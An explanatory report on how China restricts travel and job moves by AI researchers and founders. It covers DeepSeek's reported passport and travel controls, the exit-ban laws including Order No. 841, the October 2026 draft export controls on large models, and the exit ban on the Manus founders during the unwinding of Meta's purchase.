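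Alibaba had the same trouble when Lin Junyang, who led research on its Qwen models, announced his departure in March 2026. Tencent reportedly put $20 million into the laboratory he then founded. Tencent had also hired a well-known researcher from OpenAI and, reportedly, two AI developers from ByteDance. Liang's condition looks less strange given that Tencent, the largest outside investor in his round, was also one of the industry's busiest recruiters.

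### Which measures need the state?

An ordinary company with valuable secrets might well take some of these steps without any official involvement.

| Measure at DeepSeek | Who reportedly took it | Could a company do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting foreign travel by some model researchers | Company executives | Yes, if staff accept it as a condition of the job |
| Holding passports | High-Flyer | Doubtful without employees' consent |
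| Screening investors before meetings | Zhejiang government | Yes, but not with a government's information or authority |
| Telling headhunters to stop recruiting | Zhejiang government | It could ask them, but could not order them |
| Asking investors not to recruit staff | Liang | Yes |

Keeping employees' passports is the hardest measure to justify. It goes well beyond how American technology companies protect trade secrets, which is mainly through confidentiality agreements, limits on access to files and lawsuits. China's Labour Contract Law also bars employers from withholding workers' identity cards or other documents when they hire them. A private company that collected passports would be in a safer legal position if its staff had agreed or if officials had asked it to.

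The reported mention of state secrets also points towards official involvement. A company can decide for itself what its trade secrets are, but it has no power to declare something a state secret. Either officials had told DeepSeek that some of its work might qualify, or the executives were worried that officials would say so later. (Secrecy vetting has rules of its own.)

Luo moved to another Chinese company after High-Flyer had reportedly begun collecting passports. Holding an engineer's passport does not stop them from taking another job in China. If Liang was mainly worried about domestic rivals, as his demands on investors suggest, the travel limits did little for him, but they would have suited a government worried about know-how leaving the country. Liang may have had his own reasons for the limits, since foreign companies recruit Chinese researchers too. But of all the measures that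 executives or Liang reportedly took, the travel limits fit the state's interests best and the company's least.

If the province did warn headhunters away from DeepSeek, it was using its authority to protect a local company from Chinese competitors, unless the recruiters were working for foreign firms. That would be a considerable favour to Liang, but unwelcome to any of his engineers who wanted a better-paid job.

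These measures did not prevent the leak that reportedly upset Liang most. In July 2026, the transcript of an investor meeting spread online, with remarks attributed to him about China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. DeepSeek then told prospective backers that it was suspending a second funding round, partly because the posts had frustrated him, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The Information reported that the round had resumed by late August.

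Officials have treated other founders much more harshly. Regulators summoned Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing in March 2026 and later barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by the research firm TrendForce. Mint reports that DeepSeek, unlike Manus, stayed in China, raised its money in yuan and helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies improve their products for running large models. The approval rule that Bloomberg described in May 2026 still covers DeepSeek's staff, despite the company's good standing with the government. No report says whether Liang himself needs permission to travel.

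## What law lets the state stop an AI researcher from leaving?

Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since July 2013, lets a central ministry stop any Chinese citizen from leaving the country if it decides that the person may endanger national security or interests. The ministry does not have to show that the person has broken a rule. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law gave state security officials a similar power. Order No. 841, which the State Council (China's cabinet) brought into force on 15 September 2026, added a power to stop people who break technology-export rules from leaving.

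These laws let the authorities ban a particular person from leaving. None of them makes a researcher apply for permission before travelling, as the rule Bloomberg reported does for every trip by anyone on a list.

### Three routes to a ban

| | Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 12(5) | Counter-Espionage Law, Article 33 | Order No. 841, Article 4 (technology clause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The person may endanger national security or interests | The person may endanger national security or badly damage national interests once abroad, or is suspected of espionage | The person has broken export-control, technology-export or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security |
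| Who decides | A competent department of the State Council | The Ministry of State Security; for espionage suspects, state security bodies at provincial level or above | MOFCOM or another competent department of the State Council |
| How long | No limit set | "A certain period", or no stated limit for suspects | No limit set |
| Must they tell the person? | Not under this law, but Order No. 841 now requires it, with exceptions | Same | Yes, with exceptions |
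| Appeal | None named for Chinese citizens | Review of penalties and compulsory measures; exit bans not named | The notice must explain how to seek redress, but the order does not specify how |

The national legislature passed the oldest of the three, the NPC Standing Committee's *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012). Article 12 lists other grounds for an exit ban that could affect an AI engineer. Criminal suspects and people without a valid travel document may not leave. A court can also keep someone in the country while a civil case is unsettled, so a company suing a former employee over trade secrets might be able to get a ban without involving any ministry.

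A ban also blocks travel from the mainland to Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, because Article 89 of the law's Chinese text counts those trips as leaving.

Article 65 requires the authority that imposed a ban to lift it promptly once the reason for it no longer applies. This is the main limit on a ban under Article 12(5), but it is weak because the law sets no date for a review. A researcher could argue that the methods she knew were two years out of date and no longer worth protecting, but the ministry that banned her would judge that claim.

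The Counter-Espionage Law lets the security services decide whether to stop a researcher from leaving. Caixin Global's *China grants authorities more powers to fight spies* (2023) reported that the revised law gave national security officials the power to issue exit bans, compel people to answer summonses, and access data and property information. Article 33 of the NPC Standing Committee's *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (2023) allows bans on both suspected spies and people who might do harm after leaving. The revision also widened the definition of espionage from state secrets to other documents and data that bear on national security. Unpublished details of how a laboratory trains its models could conceivably qualify, but a researcher would normally have to pass them to a foreign organisation, or try to, for this to count as espionage.

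State media presented Order No. 841 to the public mainly as a travel-safety measure. *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the English announcement from the state news agency Xinhua, described safety alerts for tourists, application requirements and rules for visa agents. It mentioned "restrictive measures" only in passing and did not mention technology.

The technology clause is the last sentence of Article 4 in the State Council's regulation (2026). The same article allows bans of six months to three years on two other groups: people whom the police have detained for passport fraud or illegal border crossing, and people who break the law abroad in ways that endanger national security. Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a client note from the law firm DLA Piper, that the technology ground has no fixed limit. Somebody who exported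 a controlled technology could therefore be barred from leaving for longer than somebody who used a fraudulently obtained passport.

### Who gets told, and who can appeal

The Exit and Entry Administration Law requires an authority that imposes an exit ban to inform the border inspectors, but not the person banned. Article 6 of Order No. 841 now requires the authority to give that person the facts, reasons, legal basis and means of redress in writing. Its wording covers anyone lawfully barred from leaving, so it seems to apply to bans under the older laws too.

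Under a broad exception, the authority need not tell the person if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". A ministry using the technology clause must already have concluded that someone may have endangered industrial or technological security, so it could plausibly say that national security was involved too.

Article 6 does not require the written notice to come before the restriction takes effect, though Song and Guan, the lawyers at Han Kun, describe it in that order. Under the same article, border officers must inform the traveller according to whatever the deciding authority has sent them. An engineer could therefore learn at passport control that she is barred from leaving, but not which ministry decided it or why.

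It is unclear how a researcher could appeal an exit ban. The Exit and Entry Administration Law lets foreigners seek a review if officials detain them for investigation or deport them, but it has no similar provision for Chinese citizens under an exit ban. Under China's general rules on administrative review, requests to reconsider a ministry's decision go to that same ministry. Someone who never received the decision would struggle to challenge it.

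### What counts as breaking the technology-export rules?

Most of the rules behind the technology clause were designed for companies that sell or license technology. The basic regulation is the State Council's *中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例*, last revised in 2020. It defines an export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. That covers selling a patent, handing over a technical secret and providing a technical service. Technology can move freely unless a law or regulation restricts it.

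The restrictions are mostly in the technology export catalogue. MOFCOM's *禁止出口限制出口技术管理办法* (2009) bans the export of any technology on the prohibited list. Exporters of a technology on the restricted list need a licence from the provincial commerce department, which reviews the application with the provincial science department and has 30 working days to decide. If the technology is also a state secret, it must go through a secrecy review first.

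*Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) is a translation of the version in force, which dates from July 2025, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET describes the catalogue as one of three main lists of controlled exports, alongside two for goods with both civilian and military uses. The 2025 revision was about lithium-ion batteries. China added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

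Order No. 837, a regulation on outbound investment in force since 1 July 2026, directly addresses the harder question of when a person's travel counts as an export. Article 13 forbids moving export-banned technology out of China by posting technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training. Chen, Duan and Xie (2026), who quote the article in *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示*, another Han Kun note, see the exit-ban clause as a way of enforcing such rules at the border. According to Morrison Foerster's *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026), Order No. 837 closed what officials saw as a loophole, since the controls now clearly extend beyond formal licences and sales.

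*China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), by the international law firm CMS, concludes that the two orders together give an express legal basis for restricting Chinese citizens' travel in technology-export cases. That seems right when a company sends engineers to Singapore to rebuild its product there. It is less obviously right when an engineer resigns and finds a job abroad herself, because no one has posted her there. The passage Chen, Duan and Xie quote also covers only technology whose export is banned outright, and the government proposes to restrict the export of most advanced AI models, not ban it.

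### The October 2026 draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the technology export catalogue. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the ministries would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the export of the other 17.

The prohibited group is fairly specialised. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it includes tools that write and disguise malicious code, and AI agents for highly sensitive settings such as defence. It also includes models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data under Chinese law.

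For most researchers at DeepSeek or Alibaba, the important entry is the one restricting the core technology of large models. It would cover a model that meets any one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- **Computing power.** Training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached this level, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
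- **Size.** The model has at least two trillion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. ChinaTalk found four Chinese models above this level, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, but none from DeepSeek.
- **Ranking.** The model is among the world's top ten in public evaluations, whether for overall performance, specialised abilities, amount of use, safety, training efficiency or something else.

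The size test fits Chinese laboratories better than the computing test does. Many of them build models that have a great many parameters but save computing power by using only a small part of the network for each task. The size test may also soon cover more companies. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters. ChinaTalk notes that a laboratory could try to avoid the test by staying just under two trillion, but a good model might still qualify through the rankings.

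The ranking test is the vaguest, because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often disagree. A model that ranked ninth for training efficiency on one list might be covered even if it was far from the top for performance. DeepSeek's models could easily qualify this way despite being too small for the size test.

The Straits Times article describes a much narrower entry, covering models trained on "important data" that also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. However, Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat training on important data as a separate ground for restriction, with its own exceptions. One exception covers models in which such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training material, if they also meet several other conditions. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also presents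 the size and capability tests without requiring important data.

The entry would restrict "core technology", much of which an engineer can remember, so the definition of that term matters even more to individual researchers than which models the entry covers. The term includes a model's weights (its trained parameters), versions saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for improving training and making the finished model run faster.

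#### Open models and online access

MOFCOM told reporters how it would treat different ways of releasing a model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduced its answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Has already published the technology in papers or as open source | Outside the controls |
| Releases it as open source | An export, but with an automatic licence or similar shortcut |
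| Lets foreign customers use it through an app, a website or another online service | Outside the controls |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | An export that needs a licence |

Online users get the model's answers but not the model itself, so the ministry does not count this as moving the technology abroad. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that joint research using overseas resources would also qualify for automatic licensing. The draft would therefore leave considerable room for international work, as long as the company itself does the work and registers first.

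The draft is not yet in force, but since 16 October exporters of any of the 40 technologies have had to register with MOFCOM before they sell the technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can also require registration in other cases. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue. An exporter who failed to register would presumably have broken a technology-export rule, which could be enough to meet the first half of the test in Order No. 841.

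The procedure does not seem to have delayed open releases. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered, then released models openly and licensed them abroad, according to a social media account of the state broadcaster quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. It may have helped that both companies are well known and that the government wanted to reassure the industry.

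The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. Akin still described it as a proposal on 20 November, with the scope of both the controls and the registration duty unsettled. No report of its adoption had emerged by early December.

### Does there have to be a violation first?

Song and Guan read the technology clause narrowly. In their view, it applies only to a citizen who has broken a relevant rule in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The authorities cannot use it against someone merely because of their job or employer. If Song and Guan are right, the clause does not permit an exit ban on all senior researchers at DeepSeek.

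CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, reads the article more broadly. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), it writes that Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of export-control law or a similar rule. It links the article to the exit ban that the authorities reportedly imposed on the head of Manus in March 2026, months before the order existed.

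The text supports Song and Guan's reading. The clause applies to a citizen who "violates" the rules, and the words "may endanger" describe the possible consequences of that violation. CISTEC's reading would fit Article 12(5) of the older law better, where possible danger is the only test.

Even so, the narrow reading offers less protection than it first appears to. A person banned for passport fraud under Article 4 must already have served a period of detention for it, but the technology clause doesn't require a fine, a court judgment or any earlier finding of guilt. A ministry could presumably decide that an engineer had broken the rules and ban her from leaving on the same day. It would have many rules to choose from, because the clause covers "other regulations" as well as export controls, and it would only need to find that the breach *may* endanger security.

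An official who could not find a violation could still use Article 12(5) to stop a researcher from leaving, so the disagreement over Order No. 841 matters less for whether the state could stop her. It does affect which ministry would act and what that ministry would have to put in writing. The technology clause may be new mainly because it names MOFCOM, which is well placed to notice a breach.

These are also predictions, because CISTEC, Zhou and Chen, and Duan and Xie all published their notes in August, before the order took effect. The Manus ban came before the technology clause, so it cannot show how officials apply the clause. A ministry that now uses the clause does not have to announce the decision, and in some cases does not have to tell the person, so outsiders might hear of only some of the bans.

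### What do the reported approvals rest on?

The approvals that Bloomberg reported do not fit any of these laws very well. Song and Guan write that Order No. 841 introduced no new system of exit approvals. The Exit and Entry Administration Law allows a ministry to ban someone who may endanger national security from leaving, but it doesn't require important people to ask permission first.

Local officials, who reportedly gave the 2025 travel advice, also have limited power to stop someone from leaving. A provincial government cannot impose a ban under Article 12(5) or the technology clause, because both leave the decision to central departments. It can impose one under Order No. 841, but only after someone has broken the law abroad and returned to China. Hangzhou officials who wanted to keep a founder in the country would therefore have had to persuade him to stay or ask Beijing for a ban.

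Article 2 of the order provides a published basis for some travel advice. It requires the authorities to warn citizens about dangerous destinations and, when necessary, to dissuade them from visiting the most dangerous. But the dangers it lists are war, crime, disasters, accidents and disease, which would be hard to apply to a machine-learning workshop in California. Even where the article applies, dissuading people from going is different from forbidding them to go.

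An employer's rules are a more likely basis. A company can make approval for foreign trips a condition of employment, and an employee who ignores it risks her job even if the border police have no reason to stop her. The lawyers Song and Guan recommend that companies include foreign travel in their export-control procedures, with written records and stricter checks before departure for core technical staff. A cautious company could easily turn that advice into an approval form for everyone on its model team. The controls might spread this way in future, but that wouldn't explain how they began, because Bloomberg's sources said the requirement came from government agencies.

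Engineers who belong to the Party must already follow its travel rules, and some engineers may hold posts covered by the secrecy law, which has its own travel rules. For everyone else, officials may be relying on informal pressure, backed by the possibility of a formal ban. They could tell a founder to ask before travelling without citing any law, and he would know that a ministry could invoke Article 12(5) if he refused.

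Song (2022), in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China*, counts both explicit and implicit measures as exit regulation, and distinguishes stopping a passport holder at the border from denying someone a passport. Requiring staff at private AI firms to get approval before leaving China seems to be an implicit measure, at least while the rule remains unpublished.

The family restrictions are even harder to explain. The technology clause applies to the citizen who broke the rules. A music teacher married to an AI researcher has no model weights to export, and his wife's job does not put him in violation. Song and Guan discuss relatives, but in connection with applications for foreign nationality or residence. They write that Order No. 841's restrictions on these applications do not automatically extend to officials' spouses and children.

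They also mention that some people in public posts must report when a spouse or child moves abroad. This is a precedent for state interest in families, but it only requires the official to file a report. To ban the music teacher under Article 12(5), a ministry would have to decide that he himself might endanger national security or interests. The word "interests" is loose enough that the ministry might be able to justify a ban by arguing that his departure would make his wife more likely to emigrate. More plausibly, the agencies just told the families to ask for permission and expected them to comply.

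### One engineer, three trips

A hypothetical engineer trains models at a private laboratory in Hangzhou. She has no access to state secrets, isn't a Party member and hasn't heard that she is on any list.

If a researcher is going on holiday to Thailand and has no plans to transfer any technology, the technology clause gives no grounds for stopping her. A ministry could still use Article 12(5), but it would have to decide that she might endanger national security by going.

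Her work laptop is a bigger risk than the trip itself. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether using portable devices, cloud storage and remote access could count as moving controlled technology across the border. If she logs in from her hotel to repair a training run, her company's lawyers may at least need to consider whether that counts. She could also be stopped for lying about the trip. Under Article 3 of Order No. 841, immigration officers can ask for documents and electronic data to check a traveller's reasons, and can refuse exit to anyone who makes a false statement, such as an engineer who says she is going on holiday when she is flying to a job interview.

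If she were on the list, she would need approval for the same holiday. The published law does not make leaving without approval a ground for an exit ban, but doing so might prompt an agency to ask for one. If her employer held her passport, she could hardly leave without approval.

A researcher plans to give a talk in Singapore about an open-weight model that her laboratory has already released and described in a published paper. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has proposed to leave technology that is already public outside its export controls, so she should be able to present the paper without a licence.

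Questions from the audience could be more difficult. ChinaTalk points out that companies that publish their weights usually keep their training data, data preparation methods and training code to themselves. Suppose somebody asks why the team's earlier training runs failed. A full answer could reveal restricted training methods if the draft takes effect in its current form and the model is large enough or ranks high enough to meet one of the three tests. It is debatable whether a reply at a conference is a transfer through "trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation", but Song and Guan include spoken communication among the things companies should check. It would be sensible to agree before she leaves on what she may discuss.

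A researcher might take a job at an American laboratory, intending to use unpublished training methods she already knows. The controls seem most clearly designed to prevent this kind of move, and Song and Guan single out employees who join foreign competitors as needing special care.

Yet on the day she flies out, she may not have broken any export rule. She has not yet told her new employer anything, and changing jobs does not clearly fall under any of the cases for which MOFCOM requires registration. If she had copied files or explained the methods during her interviews, there could already be a violation. Otherwise, on Song and Guan's reading, the technology clause would not apply, and a ministry that wanted to keep her in China would have a stronger legal basis in Article 12(5). Her old employer could also sue her and ask a court to stop her from leaving. If it went to the police instead,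 she might become a criminal suspect, since illegally supplying trade secrets to a foreign organisation is a crime in China.

She could be in more danger when she comes back. She might have used the methods at work during a year in California, and if the catalogue covered them by then, MOFCOM could say that she had exported restricted technology without a licence. She could fly home to see her parents for the Spring Festival and be stopped from leaving again. If the authorities treated what she had done as unlawful activity abroad that endangered national security, they could bar her from leaving China for six months to three years. A ban under the technology clause would have no fixed limit.

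## How was the exit ban on the founders of Manus used?

In March 2026, Chinese officials reportedly stopped two founders of Manus, an AI company based in Singapore, from leaving China while the government reviewed the company's sale to Meta. By late September, after Meta had given up the company, both men were back in Singapore. No Chinese authority has publicly confirmed the ban, so the claim that China used it as leverage rests on anonymous sources and the order of events.

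### From Beijing to Singapore, and then to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little human help. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed the early version. Xiao Hong, the founder, still owned 28 per cent of that company in early 2025, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. Zhang (2025) reported that a Singapore company with the same English name had existed since August 2023, with a parent in the Cayman Islands. The foreign structure was therefore in place more than a year before Manus launched in March 2025.

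Soon after the launch, Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus. The US Treasury reportedly began examining whether the money fell under new American rules on investment in sensitive AI. In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. The company denied moving to get American chips, saying it didn't need the chips because it did not develop large language models, according to Malay Mail's *China-born AI firm Manus moves HQ to Singapore amid scrutiny* (2025).

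Beijing reportedly approved the move, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). If so, the trouble began with the sale to Meta, which Manus announced on 29 December 2025. The companies never published a price, but most reports put it at about $2 billion. Meta said Manus would close its remaining business in China, according to Gordon's *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (2026). On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would check whether the purchase complied with China's rules on technology exports, data transfers and overseas investment.

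### What officials confirmed, and what they did not

On 25 March, the Financial Times broke the news of the ban. Its three sources said that the NDRC, the economic planning agency, had summoned Xiao, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to a meeting in Beijing that month. Officials asked them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them that they could not leave China during the review. Reuters wrote in its summary of the report that they could still travel within the country. Both lived in Singapore, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

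A foreign ministry spokesman, asked about the report the next day, said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). The commerce ministry gave a similar answer on 2 April. Neither ministry denied the ban, and neither was reported to have imposed it, so their answers are weak evidence for or against it. Reuters later also reported the ban, citing five people familiar with the matter.

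It is less certain what kind of restriction it was. The Wall Street Journal reported that two executives had been advised not to leave China for the time being, which Chambers treats as guidance rather than a formal exit ban. The difference matters in law but probably mattered less to Xiao and Ji, who would have taken a large risk by trying to leave. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, a Singaporean report on the lifting of the restrictions, uses the term 边控 (border control). That fits a formal ban better, though journalists may use the term loosely.

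On 27 April the NDRC published a one-sentence decision that prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and required the parties to cancel it. *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026), from the state broadcaster CGTN, reported the news. The agency gave no reasons and did not mention the founders. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, nobody can appeal against such a decision.

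The word "project" helps to explain how China could claim authority over an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. Chinese law counts "indirect" investment in China as foreign investment. Chambers suggests that the NDRC looked beyond the Singapore company to the work that had started in Beijing, and treated Meta as the buyer of that work. The questions to Xiao and Ji support this reading, because they concerned possible violations involving Manus's "onshore Chinese entities", according to a Financial Times excerpt in OODA Loop's *China reviews $2bn Manus sale to Meta*.

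Meta's purchase of Manus was the first completed deal that China had ordered reversed under its rules for reviewing foreign investment, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a client note from an American law firm. O'Melveny says officials had reason to prefer these rules to the others they had considered. Controls on technology exports and data would not have let them undo a sale, and competition law would have required them to publish their reasoning.

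### Why it helped to have the founders in China

The NDRC could order Meta to give Manus back, but it had no direct way to enforce the order because Meta was American and Manus and its staff were abroad. However, Manus's chief executive, Xiao, and its chief scientist, Ji, were in China. While they stayed there, Meta owned a business whose two leaders could not get to their office, and both men had a strong personal reason to want the dispute settled.

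The founders could not undo the sale alone, because Meta now owned the company and somebody had to buy it back. In June, several of the original investors were planning to buy it for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), which credits The Information. They included Tencent and two Chinese venture capital firms, HSG and ZhenFund. Manus's managers were to join them, but Benchmark was not. Tencent was to take over most of Benchmark's stake and become the largest shareholder, with less than half of the company.

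An August report in the Financial Times, summarised in Diário de Notícias' *China vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, provides the clearest link between the ban and the sale. According to the report, China planned to lift the travel ban once the parties had undone the sale, and Xiao had told employees that he meant to return to Singapore soon. Regulators led by the NDRC still had to approve the final arrangements, and had assured Manus that its business would not suffer once it had met all their demands.

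Manus resumed independent operation on 1 September, Global Times reported. On 28 September it launched a new version of its product in Singapore with both founders present, according to *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, an Agence France-Presse report published by Boursorama. People familiar with the matter told Lianhe Zaobao in October that the restrictions on both men had ended and that Xiao had been travelling between China and Singapore. Nobody has published the date the restrictions ended, but they seem to have lasted five or six months.

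This sequence is good evidence that the ban served to get the sale undone as well as to keep witnesses available. If officials had needed the two men only for questioning, they could have let them leave on 27 April, when the review reached its final decision, but the ban was still in force in August. Part of the delay could have an innocent explanation. The investment rules also require the authorities to supervise how the parties carry out a decision, so officials could have regarded the case as open until Meta had handed the company over. The commerce ministry's separate questions about technology and data may also have been open.

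Meta was also under pressures other than the ban. Semafor points out that the company earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers and may not have wanted to risk that revenue. Tencent and the other Chinese investors had their own reasons to help the NDRC. Meta might have given up Manus even if Xiao and Ji had been in Singapore throughout, and no public evidence shows how much the ban affected its decision. No one has reported that an official explicitly offered the founders freedom to travel in exchange for the company.

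### Was this an ordinary investigation?

Gordon, writing in Fortune, takes a less dramatic view of the ban, noting that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving if it may investigate them. Exit bans have become common. China's supreme court database contained 188,760 records mentioning them in 2025, up from 89 in 2016, according to the rights group Safeguard Defenders, cited in a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished as *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens*. The 2016 figure looks too low to fit the much slower rise that Reuters had earlier found in the same database. The share of civil verdicts involving a ban is easier to interpret, and rose from about 0.23 per cent in 2019 to 7.3 per cent in 2025.

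But a routine ban can also be leverage. A court that stops someone from leaving during a lawsuit gives that person a reason to settle. The founders of Manus were in a similar position, but ending their dispute required the American company that had bought Manus to give it up. The founders could not end it themselves by paying a debt or answering questions. No court involvement has been reported, and officials have never said publicly which law they used.

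Xiao and Ji were under an exit ban, unlike the researchers and executives who, according to Bloomberg, must now ask permission before each trip abroad.

| | Manus founders | People on the approval list |
|---|---|---|
| Why officials chose them | Possible breaches of investment rules in one sale | Their importance to the country |
| Could they go abroad? | No | Yes, with permission |
| When does it end? | Reportedly once the sale was undone | No end point reported |

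Manus's founders did not obviously meet the second test, importance to the country. Their company had no large model of its own. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Lianhe Zaobao that Manus was valuable because it made other companies' frontier models more useful and cheaper to run.

The way the ban ended also suggests that officials cared more about the sale than about what the two men knew. Xiao and Ji knew at least as much about building agents in September as in March, yet they could leave. Meta had owned Manus for months by then, so it had already had time to learn from them. The ownership of Manus, however, had changed. Officials may have since added the pair to the approval list, because Bloomberg has not published the names on it.

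### What founders and investors concluded about Singapore

Before this case, many Chinese founders thought a company could escape Beijing's control by moving to Singapore, a practice critics call "Singapore-washing". Mohan Belani, a technology entrepreneur in Singapore, told Semafor that the Manus case had made it very clear that they were mistaken. The law firm O'Melveny similarly warns that an AI business with Chinese origins may remain within reach of Chinese regulators wherever it has its headquarters.

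Others blamed how Manus and Meta had gone about it. Grace Shao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, said companies should plan such a move well in advance and treat it as a real change in how they operate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, thought anyone in the field would have seen the danger in selling to Meta. On this view, a Chinese founder can still build a business in Singapore but should expect trouble if he sells it to an American technology giant within six months of arriving.

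The outcome supports this narrower lesson fairly well. Manus kept its Singapore headquarters, where more than 100 people were working in early December, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). In October, Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The reported valuation was $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid, although Lee cautioned that a paper valuation is not comparable with a cash sale.

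Manus made this recovery by moving closer to China. Chinese investors now dominate its ownership, it is hiring in Beijing, and it is preparing a product for the Chinese market. Stefanie Kam, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, described the result as a reorganisation that tied the company more closely to Beijing. Someone close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that officials could treat other Chinese multinationals the same way, especially those in AI.

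Some companies seem to have changed their plans. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that founders were cancelling moves abroad, sales and attempts to raise American and European money. Semafor, citing The Information, reports that Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai were considering whether to dismantle their overseas holding companies. The Manus case may not have been the only reason. Gordon notes a Bloomberg report, published days before the decision, that Beijing was considering requiring AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment, and that Moonshot and ByteDance had received warnings.

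Lawyers advise those who still want to sell to a foreign buyer to deal with the Chinese regulators first. O'Melveny suggests that companies consider approaching the NDRC before a sale, and Chambers recommends making key approvals a condition of completing it. If Meta had done this, it might have lost the deal, but it would not have had to take apart a business it had already absorbed.

Gordon expects that some founders will instead set up abroad from the start. That would remove much of the connection to China that the NDRC seems to have relied on, since there would be no research in Beijing and no Chinese company left behind. But it would not fully protect the founders. Xiao and Ji had already moved to Singapore when the NDRC summoned them, and the ban could work only because they went to China.

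## Are Chinese AI researchers kept away from foreign conferences?

Chinese institutions now produce more papers for the leading AI conferences than American ones do, but their researchers do not always attend to present them. The travel controls may explain some of these absences, but the public explanations for 2026 are mostly about visas and a dispute over American sanctions.

Conferences matter more in AI than in most sciences because researchers publish much of their best work there instead of in journals. Experts review each paper, and one of its authors normally presents it in person. Companies also recruit at conferences. A researcher who stays at home can still publish, but misses the conversations that follow the presentations.

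An author may be missing for at least four reasons.

| Reason | Who decides | What outsiders are likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| Official advice, or refused approval | Chinese officials | A paper without its author, and usually no explanation |
| Withdrawn funding or recognition | Chinese funding bodies and professional societies | A public notice, then perhaps fewer submissions |
| Exclusion by the organisers, or a refused visa | The conference or the host country | A published rule, or complaints from those who could not go |
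| Company secrecy | The employer | Often no paper at all |

The same person can face more than one of these obstacles. For example, an Alibaba engineer without permission to travel might not have got a visa anyway.

### Two founders who stayed away

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Liang Wenfeng had refused to attend the Paris AI summit and that another founder had cancelled a trip to the United States. These two cases are the main evidence that official advice has kept AI leaders away from foreign events. The Asia Business Daily, summarising the Journal's article, presents Liang's refusal as a result of the official instructions to avoid the West.

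Liang's refusal of the invitation does not prove that anyone ordered him to decline. France is an American ally, so the advice covered the trip, and Liang may have followed it without a specific instruction. He may instead have been too busy to go or had little interest in meeting people, since the summit took place only three weeks after the release of R1 and he was also turning away investors at about that time.

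The cancelled trip is more direct evidence, because the Journal's sources said the founder cancelled it on official instructions. If they were right, this was an order in practice, whatever officials called it. However, the published accounts do not give the purpose of the trip, which could have been a conference, an investor meeting or a customer visit.

Neither case is much evidence about researchers, because both men ran companies and the Paris summit was a gathering of political leaders and executives, where attendees did not have to present papers. The later approval rule applies to every foreign destination, so it could affect scientific conferences more, but nobody has reported a case involving one.

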